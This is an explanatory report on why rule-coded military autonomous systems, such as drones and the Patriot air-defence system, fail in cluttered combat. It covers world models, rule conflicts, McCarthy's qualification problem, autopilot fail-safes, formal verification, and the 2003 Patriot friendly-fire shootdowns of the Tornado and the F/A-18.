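# Why rule-coded autonomous systems fail in cluttered combat, and why sense-and-avoid is not enough

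## What are rule-coded autonomy and sense-and-avoid?

Many military drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and air-defence systems are *rule-coded*, meaning that they act on rules programmers wrote before the mission began. A drone might be programmed to fly home if its radio link fails, or to turn away if an object comes within ten metres. Some of these systems also have *sense-and-avoid*, the ability to detect an obstacle or another vehicle and manoeuvre in time to miss it. Autopilots and industrial plants have run on written rules for decades, mostly well. In combat, rule-coded machines have to operate among smoke, wreckage, crowds and radio jamming, against an opponent who benefits from their errors.

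### The loop inside a small drone

An operator might send a quadcopter to photograph a crossroads two kilometres away and come back. The quadcopter carries a satellite-navigation receiver, accelerometers and gyroscopes, a camera, a laser range-finder that reaches about 30 metres, and a radio link to the operator. Its computer runs one loop many times a second from take-off to landing.

The sensors produce raw measurements, some of them wrong, of the drone's position, its tilt and its distance from surfaces that reflect the laser. Software merges these into a *world model*, the machine's estimate of where it is, what surrounds it and how those things are moving. For example, the model might place the drone 40 metres up, heading north at 10 metres a second, with something solid 25 metres ahead. The *planner* is the software that uses the world model to choose a path or sequence of actions,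 in this case perhaps a climb of five metres. A controller then converts that choice into speeds for the four motors. As the drone moves, the sensor readings change and the process repeats.

Everything the planner does depends on the estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2017) says the keys to an effective autonomous system are an accurate world model and timely updates to it. Late updates add to *latency*, the delay between an obstacle becoming detectable and the machine starting to respond. At 10 metres a second, a machine with half a second of latency travels five metres before it starts to respond.

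The detail the model needs depends on where the machine operates. Cummings observes that a typical drone at altitude can rely mostly on maps of preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, with radar to confirm which heights are clear. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and estimate where each will be in the next few seconds. A quadcopter flying below the treetops has a problem much more like the car's.

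Hand-written rules are mainly in the planner. The simplest form is a single if–then rule, such as "if the battery falls below 25 per cent, fly home". As rules are added, programmers need a way to stop them from contradicting one another. One of two common arrangements is a *finite-state machine*, which divides the mission into modes (take off, transit, photograph, return, land), keeps exactly one of them active, and lists the events that switch it from one mode to another. Five modes allow twenty possible switches, and someone has to decide whether to permit each one and on what condition.

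A *behaviour tree* arranges the rules as branches in order of priority, and the program checks them from the top on every pass. A drone's branches might be, in order, to land if the battery is nearly empty, go home if the link has failed, sidestep if anything is within ten metres, and otherwise fly to the next waypoint. Programmers can add a branch without rewriting every switch, but they have to decide the order in advance. If the battery runs low over a river, this drone will land in the river, because the landing branch comes first and no branch checks for water.

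Rules also apply earlier in the loop, where they are easier to overlook. To reduce false alarms from dust and insects, a programmer may have the software discard any laser reading that appears in only one scan. This rule is sensible, but it also limits what can enter the world model, and it may exclude a thin cable that the beam hits only occasionally.

Some rules set a *fail-safe behaviour*, which is a pre-set response to a fault or lost link, such as stopping, landing or returning. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can land itself when it loses communication, though Cummings adds that nobody had yet shown that it could reason through every situation it might meet. Armed machines also need a rule about firing. For unmanned platforms whose weapons engage only targets that a person has selected, the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous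 weapons required designers to ensure that a weak or broken link would not lead the weapon to select new targets.

### Automated, autonomous, and a ladder of reasoning

Cummings calls a machine "automated" if it reasons by a clear if–then–else structure, so that the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. She calls a machine "autonomous" if it reasons probabilistically, making a best guess from its sensor data, so it may behave differently when given the same input twice. By these definitions the quadcopter is automated, even when it flies far from its operator. In the updated text of her paper, a chapter in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), she also classed the military drones then in operation as automated, including those that take off, photograph a target and return by themselves.

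The distinction is less clean in a real machine, because the quadcopter estimates its own position probabilistically and then applies a rigid rule to that estimate. "The same input" means the same numbers from the sensors, which hardly ever recur outdoors, so a fully deterministic drone can still take different paths over the same field on two mornings. Determinism lets an engineer replay the recorded inputs and find the rule responsible for the drone's behaviour. When the surroundings do repeat, the behaviour repeats too. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes driverless mining trucks that followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, until programmers added some variation.

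The same article describes four ascending levels of reasoning. Cummings took three from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, added the fourth, and plotted them against uncertainty, meaning how much information about the situation is missing, degraded or unknown.

Skill-based behaviour is the lowest level. Holding an aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed, for example, means measuring the difference between its actual and intended state and correcting it. Machines do this better than people because human attention fades after 20 to 30 minutes and nerves and muscles add a lag of about half a second. The next level is rule-based behaviour. For example, when a warning light comes on, the pilot finds the right procedure in the manual and follows it. Following the steps is easy to automate, but recognising which procedure applies is harder, especially when several systems fail together or one alarm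 can indicate different faults.

Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored procedure quite fits. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 after take-off from New York, and the captain had to judge whether he could reach an airport or should ditch in the Hudson River. He ditched, and everyone survived. The aircraft's software still trimmed it and computed the ideal glide speed, so skill-based control, the lowest level, remained automated. Expertise is the highest level, and people acquire it by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Cummings considers a pilot who has handled many failures more of an expert than one with thousands of uneventful hours.

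For the quadcopter, staying level is a skill and turning home on a low battery is a rule. Responding to a column of refugees where the operator expected an empty crossroads requires a higher level of reasoning. Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, presents the scheme as a way for people of different technical backgrounds to think about dividing work between humans and machines. It organises the problem but does not by itself prove what computers cannot do. Her view that computers could not reach the higher levels describes the software of 2014 to 2018. Her point about rules holds up better, because a stored procedure helps only if the system recognises when it applies.

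Other writers use "autonomous" more broadly. In *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) reviewed more than 100 American planning documents and found no agreement on what the word meant. A 2011 Pentagon roadmap was close to Cummings's usage, reserving "autonomous" for systems that direct themselves toward a goal. A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the search for a definition a waste of time and money and counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomy.

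Weapons policy mostly defines autonomy by the task a system performs, regardless of its software. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026) object in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this covers missile interceptors and even landmines, which is a fair objection if the aim is to regulate one kind of machine. United Nations negotiators have nonetheless moved in the same direction. Under the draft wording in the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. That almost exactly describes a rule-coded weapon, for which a person writes the target description and the machine finds the match. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has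 been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

This report uses "autonomous" in the broad sense, to mean that a machine performs a task without a person controlling it at the time. That sense suits a report about what happens in the field, where the people near a machine have no interest in how its software works. "Rule-coded" describes how the machine chooses what to do. The main alternative is a learned system, which developers train on data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift from rules to learning in military decision-support software, which began with intricate hand-built decision trees.

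### Three kinds of clutter

*Clutter* means objects, signals or traffic that block movement, hide what matters or resemble it. These problems affect different parts of the loop.

Physical clutter, such as trees, wires, rubble and street walls, takes up free space and leaves the planner fewer paths and less time. Cummings says drones navigate more easily than cars because their sensors are mature and the density of obstacles is low. A drone loses the second advantage as soon as it descends into a wood or a ruined street.

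Smoke, dust, stray radar echoes and jamming are sensory clutter. They can cause a drone's world model to lose an existing gap between two trees or put it in the wrong place. This can happen even if nobody is targeting the drone. Lundgren and Wood note that many jamming attacks cover an area and deny a capability to whatever is inside it.

Identity is another source of clutter, because friends, civilians and enemies can look alike. Even when every sensor works and every path is clear, the machine can lack a fact that its rule depends on, such as whether the truck ahead is hostile. Cummings judged it orders of magnitude harder to identify a specific truck carrying specific people, with enough certainty to fire, than to tell a car from a bicycle. A burning lorry at a crossroads can combine all these kinds of clutter, because it blocks the road, its smoke hides whatever is behind it, and it may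 belong to either army or to a civilian.

### Two meanings of sense-and-avoid

In aviation, sense-and-avoid means keeping clear of other aircraft. Pilots must look out and give way, and a drone with nobody on board needs equipment to do this. Regulators now call it "detect and avoid". The other aircraft is usually far off, often broadcasts its position by transponder, and follows right-of-way rules that make its next move fairly predictable.

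Roboticists use "sense-and-avoid" to mean steering around nearby obstacles such as branches, walls, cables and people. These obstacles are metres away, the robot has seconds or less to react, and a cable doesn't broadcast a signal. Grabowski and Rajkowski describe a Black Hawk helicopter that did this in November 2012. With limited human intervention, it flew for two hours through a valley near San Jose at about 200 feet, scanned the terrain with a laser range-finder to avoid obstacles, and landed in a forest clearing.

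Equipment that helps a drone avoid obstacles may be useless for avoiding aircraft, and vice versa. The quadcopter's 30-metre laser is adequate for flying slowly among trees, but a helicopter closing at 60 metres a second covers that distance in half a second. A transponder receiver gives no warning of a power line. So the claim that a drone "has sense-and-avoid" means little unless we know which hazard its makers designed it to avoid. Below, the term refers to avoiding obstacles unless the subject is air traffic.

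Cummings places obstacle avoidance at the rule-based level. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the machine follows a procedure to steer, brake or both. The procedure can work very well, and Cummings's 2014 article cites evidence that cars with radar brake much more effectively than people do. But the procedure depends entirely on detection, which she describes as less reliable in rain or snow and on roads with standing water. Adding sense-and-avoid to a rule-coded machine therefore adds one more rule, with a sensor reading as its condition.

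### Brittleness

*Brittleness* means that a system performs well in the conditions its designers planned for but fails abruptly slightly outside them. A system's *operating envelope* is the stated set of conditions in which engineers have designed and tested it to work. Cummings attributes the brittleness of rule-level algorithms to their design, because they can account only for the quantifiable variables that someone identified as critical at that stage. In a nuclear plant, designers can identify nearly all of these variables because the rules follow from physics and the sensors are highly reliable, so automation does well. When weather or enemy movement is involved, she argues, nobody can list every relevant variable beforehand. She also describes algorithms that learn from data as brittle.

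A brittle system can fail even when every part works as its designers intended, whereas ordinary unreliability involves a part that stops working. In 2009, for example, ice caused the airspeed sensing system of Air France Flight 447 to give the pilots false information, and they could not cope with the uncertainty that followed.

Suppose the quadcopter, with its filter against single-scan readings, makes a thousand clean flights over farmland and then moves to a valley strung with thin cables. The laser and motors work, and the software discards the faint returns as its programmer intended, so the drone hits a cable. The next drone on that route will probably hit it too. Another thousand flights over farmland would not have exposed the fault. If a motor failed once in a thousand flights, a fleet of a thousand drones would lose about one machine in each round of flights, and a spare motor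 would help. The fleet would lose no drones to the filter over farmland but would lose most of those that enter the valley, and a backup computer running the same filter would not help because it would discard the same returns.

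## Why can programmers not write a rule for every battlefield situation?

Programmers could have given the drone that hit the cable one more rule, telling it to keep faint laser returns when it flies through a valley. Rule-coded systems often grow this way, with a new rule after each accident, but *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017) argues that this process would not produce a complete set. The paper covers uncrewed combat aircraft, which at the time could follow waypoints, steady themselves in wind and sometimes land on a carrier, while people still controlled the weapons. It calls rules impractical for anything more ambitious, such as evading an interceptor or recognising a new threat, because the possible situations multiply too fast for anyone to write a rule for each, designers cannot imagine them all, and every rule depends on particular sensors.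 It does not discuss rules that contradict each other, which cause at least as much trouble.

Husain was affiliated with SparkCognition, an artificial-intelligence company, and the paper proposes a learned controller without testing one. Its argument therefore needs checking, mostly with arithmetic.

### Counting the situations

Suppose a drone's software tracks 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link is up, whether the battery is below 25 per cent and whether anything is within ten metres. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so 30 of them give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. A programmer who spent one minute on each combination would need about 2,040 years. This growth is called *combinatorial explosion*. The right response usually also depends on what happened earlier, which adds more cases. For example, a link that failed two seconds ago is more likely to come back than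 one that failed ten minutes ago. Rules that covered every pair of successive combinations would have to handle 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 1.15 billion billion.

The number of possible situations alone does not prove that programmers can't cover them, because nobody programs a drone by writing a separate rule for each one. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, the rule "if the battery is below 25 per cent, fly home" applies whatever the other 29 conditions are, so it covers half of all the combinations, some 537 million. Thirty rules of this kind, one for each condition, cover every combination except the one in which no condition holds.

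General rules overlap, so they can conflict. Thirty rules can be triggered in 1,073,741,824 combinations, and all but 31 of these involve at least two rules. Many combinations will never occur, and in many others the rules require compatible actions. The programmer can settle the remaining conflicts by ranking the 30 rules, but this works only if some fixed ranking gives a tolerable result in every situation.

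### Four sensible rules

The quadcopter at the crossroads might have these four rules, with the highest priority first:

1. If the battery falls below 10 per cent, land at once.
2. If anything solid is within ten metres, move away from it.
3. If the edge of a forbidden zone is within 20 metres, move away from it.
4. If the radio link has been silent for ten seconds, fly home.

Each rule is sensible on its own. A controlled landing is better than a fall. The forbidden zone surrounds a friendly air-defence unit whose crew shoots at drones it doesn't recognise. The lost-link rule brings back a drone that nobody can steer.

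A jammer near the crossroads now blocks both the radio link and satellite navigation. After ten seconds, rule 4 turns the quadcopter south, toward home. The drone keeps estimating its position from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, but small errors accumulate, and before long the estimate is 150 metres too far east. Partway home, the estimate puts the drone 20 metres from the edge of the forbidden zone, when it is actually 170 metres away.

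Rule 3 outranks rule 4, so the drone moves west. On that side, smoke from a burning fuel depot reflects the laser like a wall, and the gap between the smoke and the supposed edge is only 25 metres wide. Either rule 2 or rule 3 applies at every point in the gap, so the drone never follows rule 4. It moves back and forth about 15 metres from the nonexistent edge until its battery reaches 10 per cent, then lands under rule 1 in a field nobody chose as a landing site. A human pilot would have backed out and tried another way round, but none of the rules covers that.

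After the loss, the programmer moves the lost-link rule above the forbidden-zone rule. If the same flight happened again, the drone would stay clear of the smoke, cross the imaginary edge of the zone, leave the jammed area and regain its link. A week later, a hill interrupts the link on a different flight. Satellite navigation is working and the position estimate is correct, but the straight line home crosses the real zone. The drone flies into the zone, which the old rule order would have prevented, and the crew shoots it down.

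The programmer could add an exception, so that the lost-link rule wins only when satellite navigation has failed as well. Then a jammed drone that really is beside the zone will enter it. The software can't tell the real edge of the zone from an imaginary one, so any order of priority that handles one case will mishandle the other, and an opponent who learns the order can set up the case it mishandles. Landing immediately whenever the link fails would keep the drone out of the zone, but a drone would be lost every time a hill blocked the signal.

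### What real autopilots do

PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, ranks its fail-safe responses by severity. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the responses, from least to most severe, are a warning, holding position, returning, landing and stopping the motors, and the software takes the most severe one when several fail-safes trigger together. If an operator has chosen "return" for one kind of lost link and "land" for another, a drone that loses both will land, whatever is underneath. Returning needs a valid global position. Without one, a multicopter on an autonomous mission lands instead, and with no position estimate at all it descends. These rules are a reasonable way to handle a missing position, but they do much less about an estimate that is wrong and still passes the validity check, as the quadcopter's did.

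ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot, has a different set of rules for aeroplanes. Its *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short stage after signal loss, when the aircraft can circle in case the link returns, and a long stage that triggers a lasting response. After more than 20 seconds without GPS, the aircraft switches to dead reckoning, working out its position from its speed and heading until the GPS signal returns. Both sets of rules make sense for some flights.

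PX4's manual also shows how rules can interfere with one another. The development version lets an operator set an inner boundary, where the drone might hold position, inside an outer one, where it might respond more drastically, such as by cutting its motors. The software does not check whether the operator has placed an alternative return point between the two. If so, a drone flying there for safety triggers the inner boundary on the way. Fixed-wing aircraft hold position by circling, and a circle that starts at the inner boundary can cross the outer one. If the outer response is also to hold, a new circle there would carry the aircraft farther out, so PX4's developers wrote an exception that keeps the original circle. Both problems arise with only two boundaries and a handful of responses, even without an enemy or smoke.

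### MYCIN and the missing exception

Artificial-intelligence researchers discovered the limits of written rules long before anyone used such rules in small drones. In the 1970s and 1980s they built *expert systems*, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, commonly as if–then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. If a rule's pattern matched the facts in the database, the program carried out that rule's action. Otherwise it tried another rule.

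In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) reported that the medical expert system MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that because nobody had treated the diarrhoea. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

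McCarthy thought such programs were brittle partly because they usually don't detect when a case is beyond their limits. MYCIN sometimes did. When given a bacterium that researchers came to understand only after the program was finished, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". That is a fairly safe failure, since the doctor knows to look elsewhere. The cholera answer is more dangerous because it looks like any other answer, and the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 failed in much the same way. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well provided its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. A drone whose link is jammed has no such user, and it can't decline to choose, because it must still hover, land or fly on.

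Programmers could give the drone a rule about smoke, just as they could give MYCIN a rule about diarrhoea, but no list of exceptions to a rule is ever complete. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). His example is the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, if they are unbroken and fit each other, and if any number of further requirements are met. McCarthy also imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes using a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. After hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

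"Fly home if the link fails" is a rule of the same sort. It works if the landing site is still there, friendly troops still hold it, the wind hasn't changed, and nobody is following the drone to find its operator. A programmer can add a check for any of these conditions once somebody has thought of it.

Ordinary logic is badly suited to rules like this because adding a fact can never remove a conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, this makes it impossible to express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. McCarthy proposed *circumscription*, which lets a program assume that nothing prevents the boat from working unless the known facts imply that something does. If the program later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion. The programmer therefore no longer has to list every exception before the rule can apply. But McCarthy acknowledged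 that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A drone using this method would still return to a field that the enemy captured an hour ago if it had no information about the capture.

McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, because someone has to think of the sea monster before anyone can assign it a low probability. I find no good answer to this in the engineering literature on fail-safes, where every threshold concerns a hazard that someone has already identified.

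People can't write the complete list either, so the qualification problem does not show that human judgement is reliable in combat. But a person on the spot can add an exception on meeting it, while the drone's programmer finished work weeks earlier. A rule also stores knowledge in a form that suits only one purpose. In the same 1984 lecture, McCarthy observed that someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one or explain one, whereas a rule of MYCIN's type holds the fact only as part of a specific procedure. The quadcopter's second rule treats smoke only as something to move away from, so the drone can't use it as cover or as a sign that the depot is on fire.

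### Thresholds that belong to one sensor

Many rules contain a number that works only for the equipment on which engineers tuned it, as in the quadcopter's single-scan filter. Suppose the quadcopter's laser scans ten times a second, and an insect crosses the beam in 0.04 seconds. The insect appears in one scan at most, and the filter removes it. If engineers fit a better laser that scans 50 times a second, the same insect appears in at least two scans and passes the filter, so the drone starts dodging insects even though its rules haven't changed.

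PX4 has a similar problem that is harder to notice. One of its fail-safes sends the drone home when the remaining flight time drops to the time needed for the return. Some batteries do not supply the estimate of remaining flight time that this fail-safe requires. With such a battery, the fail-safe never triggers and, according to the manual, there is no warning. The drone then has only the cruder protection of fixed battery levels.

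Husain and Porter cite the work of rewriting rules after every sensor change as a reason to move to learning, but their own design includes a remedy that works just as well with rules. A layer of software translates each sensor's raw output into a common description, such as an object's position, speed, heading and type, and the rest of the system uses only that description. The layer handles differences in format between sensors, but not differences in accuracy. A position accurate to two metres and one accurate to 20 fit the same description, but a ten-metre avoidance rule is safe only with the first.

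### Planners and proofs

A drone can use a planner to compute its response to an arrangement of obstacles that no programmer ever saw, rather than look the response up in a list. The ground vehicles in *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) do this with a standard technique called the dynamic window approach. At each step, the software considers the speeds and turning rates that the vehicle can reach before the next step. It picks the best with one formula that scores progress, clearance and smoothness, so programmers do not need to write an enormous number of rules about particular obstacles.

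A planner that searched a wider area would probably have taken the quadcopter around the smoke. But it would still have treated the imaginary edge as real, because it computes routes through the world model. If the only way home crossed that edge, whether the drone took it would depend on the penalty the programmer had set for entering a forbidden zone. Setting that penalty involves the same choice as before, because a penalty low enough to let the drone cross an imaginary zone would also let it enter a real one.

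In *formal verification*, engineers write a mathematical model of the system's possible states and how it moves between them, then state a property that should always hold. Software either proves that the property holds in every state of the model or finds a violation, in which case it can produce the sequence of events that leads there. The four conditions in the example have only 16 combinations, so a computer could check them almost instantly. Larger models are harder, but verification tools can check many states together without visiting each one, so even a billion combinations may be manageable.

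How useful a proof is depends on the property it checks. "A drone that loses its link eventually gets home or lands" is true of the quadcopter, which landed in the wrong field with an almost empty battery. "It gets home or lands within five minutes" would be more useful, because a checker could find, before the flight, the drone shuttling between an obstacle and a forbidden zone. But a proof covers only the states in the model. If the model assumes that the estimated position equals the true one, it does not contain the imaginary edge, and no proof will reveal a drone stopping there. Engineers can add position error to the model, but they then have to think of smoke that looks solid and of a captured landing site, which is the qualification problem again.

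Verification is better suited to catching software that departs from its own specification. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if this happened, but FlightGlobal reported that it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operator regained control through another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The rule to return to base was sound, and carefully checking the code against it might have exposed the fault.

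Scale is another difficulty. According to Grabowski and Rajkowski's survey, engineers usually manage complexity by testing parts separately, but failures often occur where the parts meet, including parts that their designers thought were independent. The quadcopter's obstacle rule and zone rule would each have passed a separate test. One of the planning documents in the survey, a 2010 Air Force study, described highly adaptable systems as "inherently unverifiable by today's methods". That judgement is old and concerns machines that change their own behaviour, so it does not apply directly to four fixed rules.

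### Why engineers still choose rules

Dong and colleagues give two reasons why researchers still build fighting machines around finite-state machines despite these problems. People can trace a rule-based decision to the condition that produced it, and decades of development have made such systems comparatively reliable. They worry that a purely learned system might do something bizarre on a battlefield that nobody could explain.

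In a swarm, each machine has to respond to enemies, obstacles and teammates at once, and the conditions for different modes often conflict. The result can be *jitter*, in which a machine keeps switching between incompatible actions, or *deadlock*, in which it gets stuck in one mode. The quadcopter between the smoke and the edge was jittering. A deadlocked machine may obstruct the others, and idle drone boats have caused this kind of problem in American trials. Earlier researchers tried adding waiting periods, which can delay decisions, or extra modes, which make the rules more complicated.

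The team's solution keeps the rules and adds a neural network. Each machine has five modes (search, track, escape, cooperate and support), and people decide which modes can follow which. The network uses the movements of the machine, its teammates and its enemies to estimate the probability of each permitted switch, and the software makes the most probable one. Training penalises both jitter and deadlock. In simulated battles with three, five and ten machines, this hybrid won nearly every one against opponents running an ordinary finite-state machine. A plain finite-state machine did much worse, plain if–then rules did worst, and both got worse as the number of machines grew.

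This is good evidence that learning can settle conflicts between known conditions, but weak evidence about the rest of the problem. The simulated arena measured 22 by 15 metres. The physical experiment used three ground vehicles on each side. A motion-capture system supplied every vehicle's precise position, and a central computer worked out the switches and sent them over a link. The experiment therefore excluded the lost link and the wrong position estimate that trapped the quadcopter.

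Husain and Porter's design also keeps a written rule, for much the same reason as the swarm team's. Nobody can guarantee what a learning controller will do, so they would place a hard limit on its actions that the controller cannot override. A forbidden zone is one such limit, but the aircraft must still know its own position to enforce it.

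## What went wrong when Patriot's rules met crowded skies in 2003?

The US Army took Patriot, its main ground-based air-defence system, into Iraq in March 2003. This rule-coded weapon tracks objects by radar, classifies them by written criteria and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. During the invasion, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and one battery's radar locked on to another American jet, whose pilot fired at the radar.

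### How a track gets its label

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch radar screens. Each symbol on the screens represents a *track*, a series of radar returns that the software has already joined together and labelled, for example as a friend, an unknown or a hostile missile.

Patriot's software judges a track's speed and altitude, as Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* explains. It also uses the flight path and *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which ground equipment sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4.

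Patriot crews in 2003 were watching mainly for ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's emissions. In simplified form, the rule classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if its flight profile fell within certain limits and it did not reply to the IFF signal. An aircraft with a failed transponder could meet both conditions while descending toward a battery.

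In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more traffic and a track is much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for people to handle each step.

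### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries deployed had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could cause a death.

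Suppose a rule recognises every real missile and mislabels one friendly flight in 5,000. Over 41,000 flights, it would label about eight friendly flights as missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half of its missile labels would be wrong. Over 100 flights, it would probably make no such mistakes. The error rate is invented, but any rule that sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles can work well in an empty sky and become untrustworthy in a busy one, even if it gets no worse at telling them apart.

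There were warnings before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) recalls that when he was a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, its screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes.

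### The Tornado, 22 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just started its descent from about 17,900 feet when a Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an IFF reply, got none, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

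The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). One was Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's descent fitted these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

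The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the board rejected the idea that the navigator had switched the IFF off. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

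The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of its software mode.

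The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. Waiting would probably have prevented it too, because the software would have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own investigation. The investigation blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account explains more, because the failed transponder accounts for why the Tornado didn't identify itself but not for why the software could mistake a jet coming in to land for a missile.

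### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributes this to the crew leaving the system on automatic while they took cover, and to the radar misidentifying the jet as hostile. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at it. AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties.

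A Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Within two days, another friendly aircraft fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery. The pilot's inference was reasonable over enemy territory but wrong, which is some reason to be cautious about blaming software alone.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley says they kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard worked only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in. A person could easily take "ready" to mean prepared to fire, but in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready would fire it if a missile track was already on the screen.

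Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that his last email home had listed American Patriots among his top concerns. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the Patriot system to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on White's jet, killing him at age 30.

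Central Command gave a different account of the error, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and notified the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the investigators' public summary gave no details.

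These accounts differ on whether the radar showed a phantom or misread a real aircraft, and the question may never be settled, since Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Either way, the crews appear to have given too much weight to agreement between batteries. If two batteries each wrongly report a missile once in 1,000 observations, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only one time in a million. But if the same interference or software misleads both, the second report adds very little evidence.

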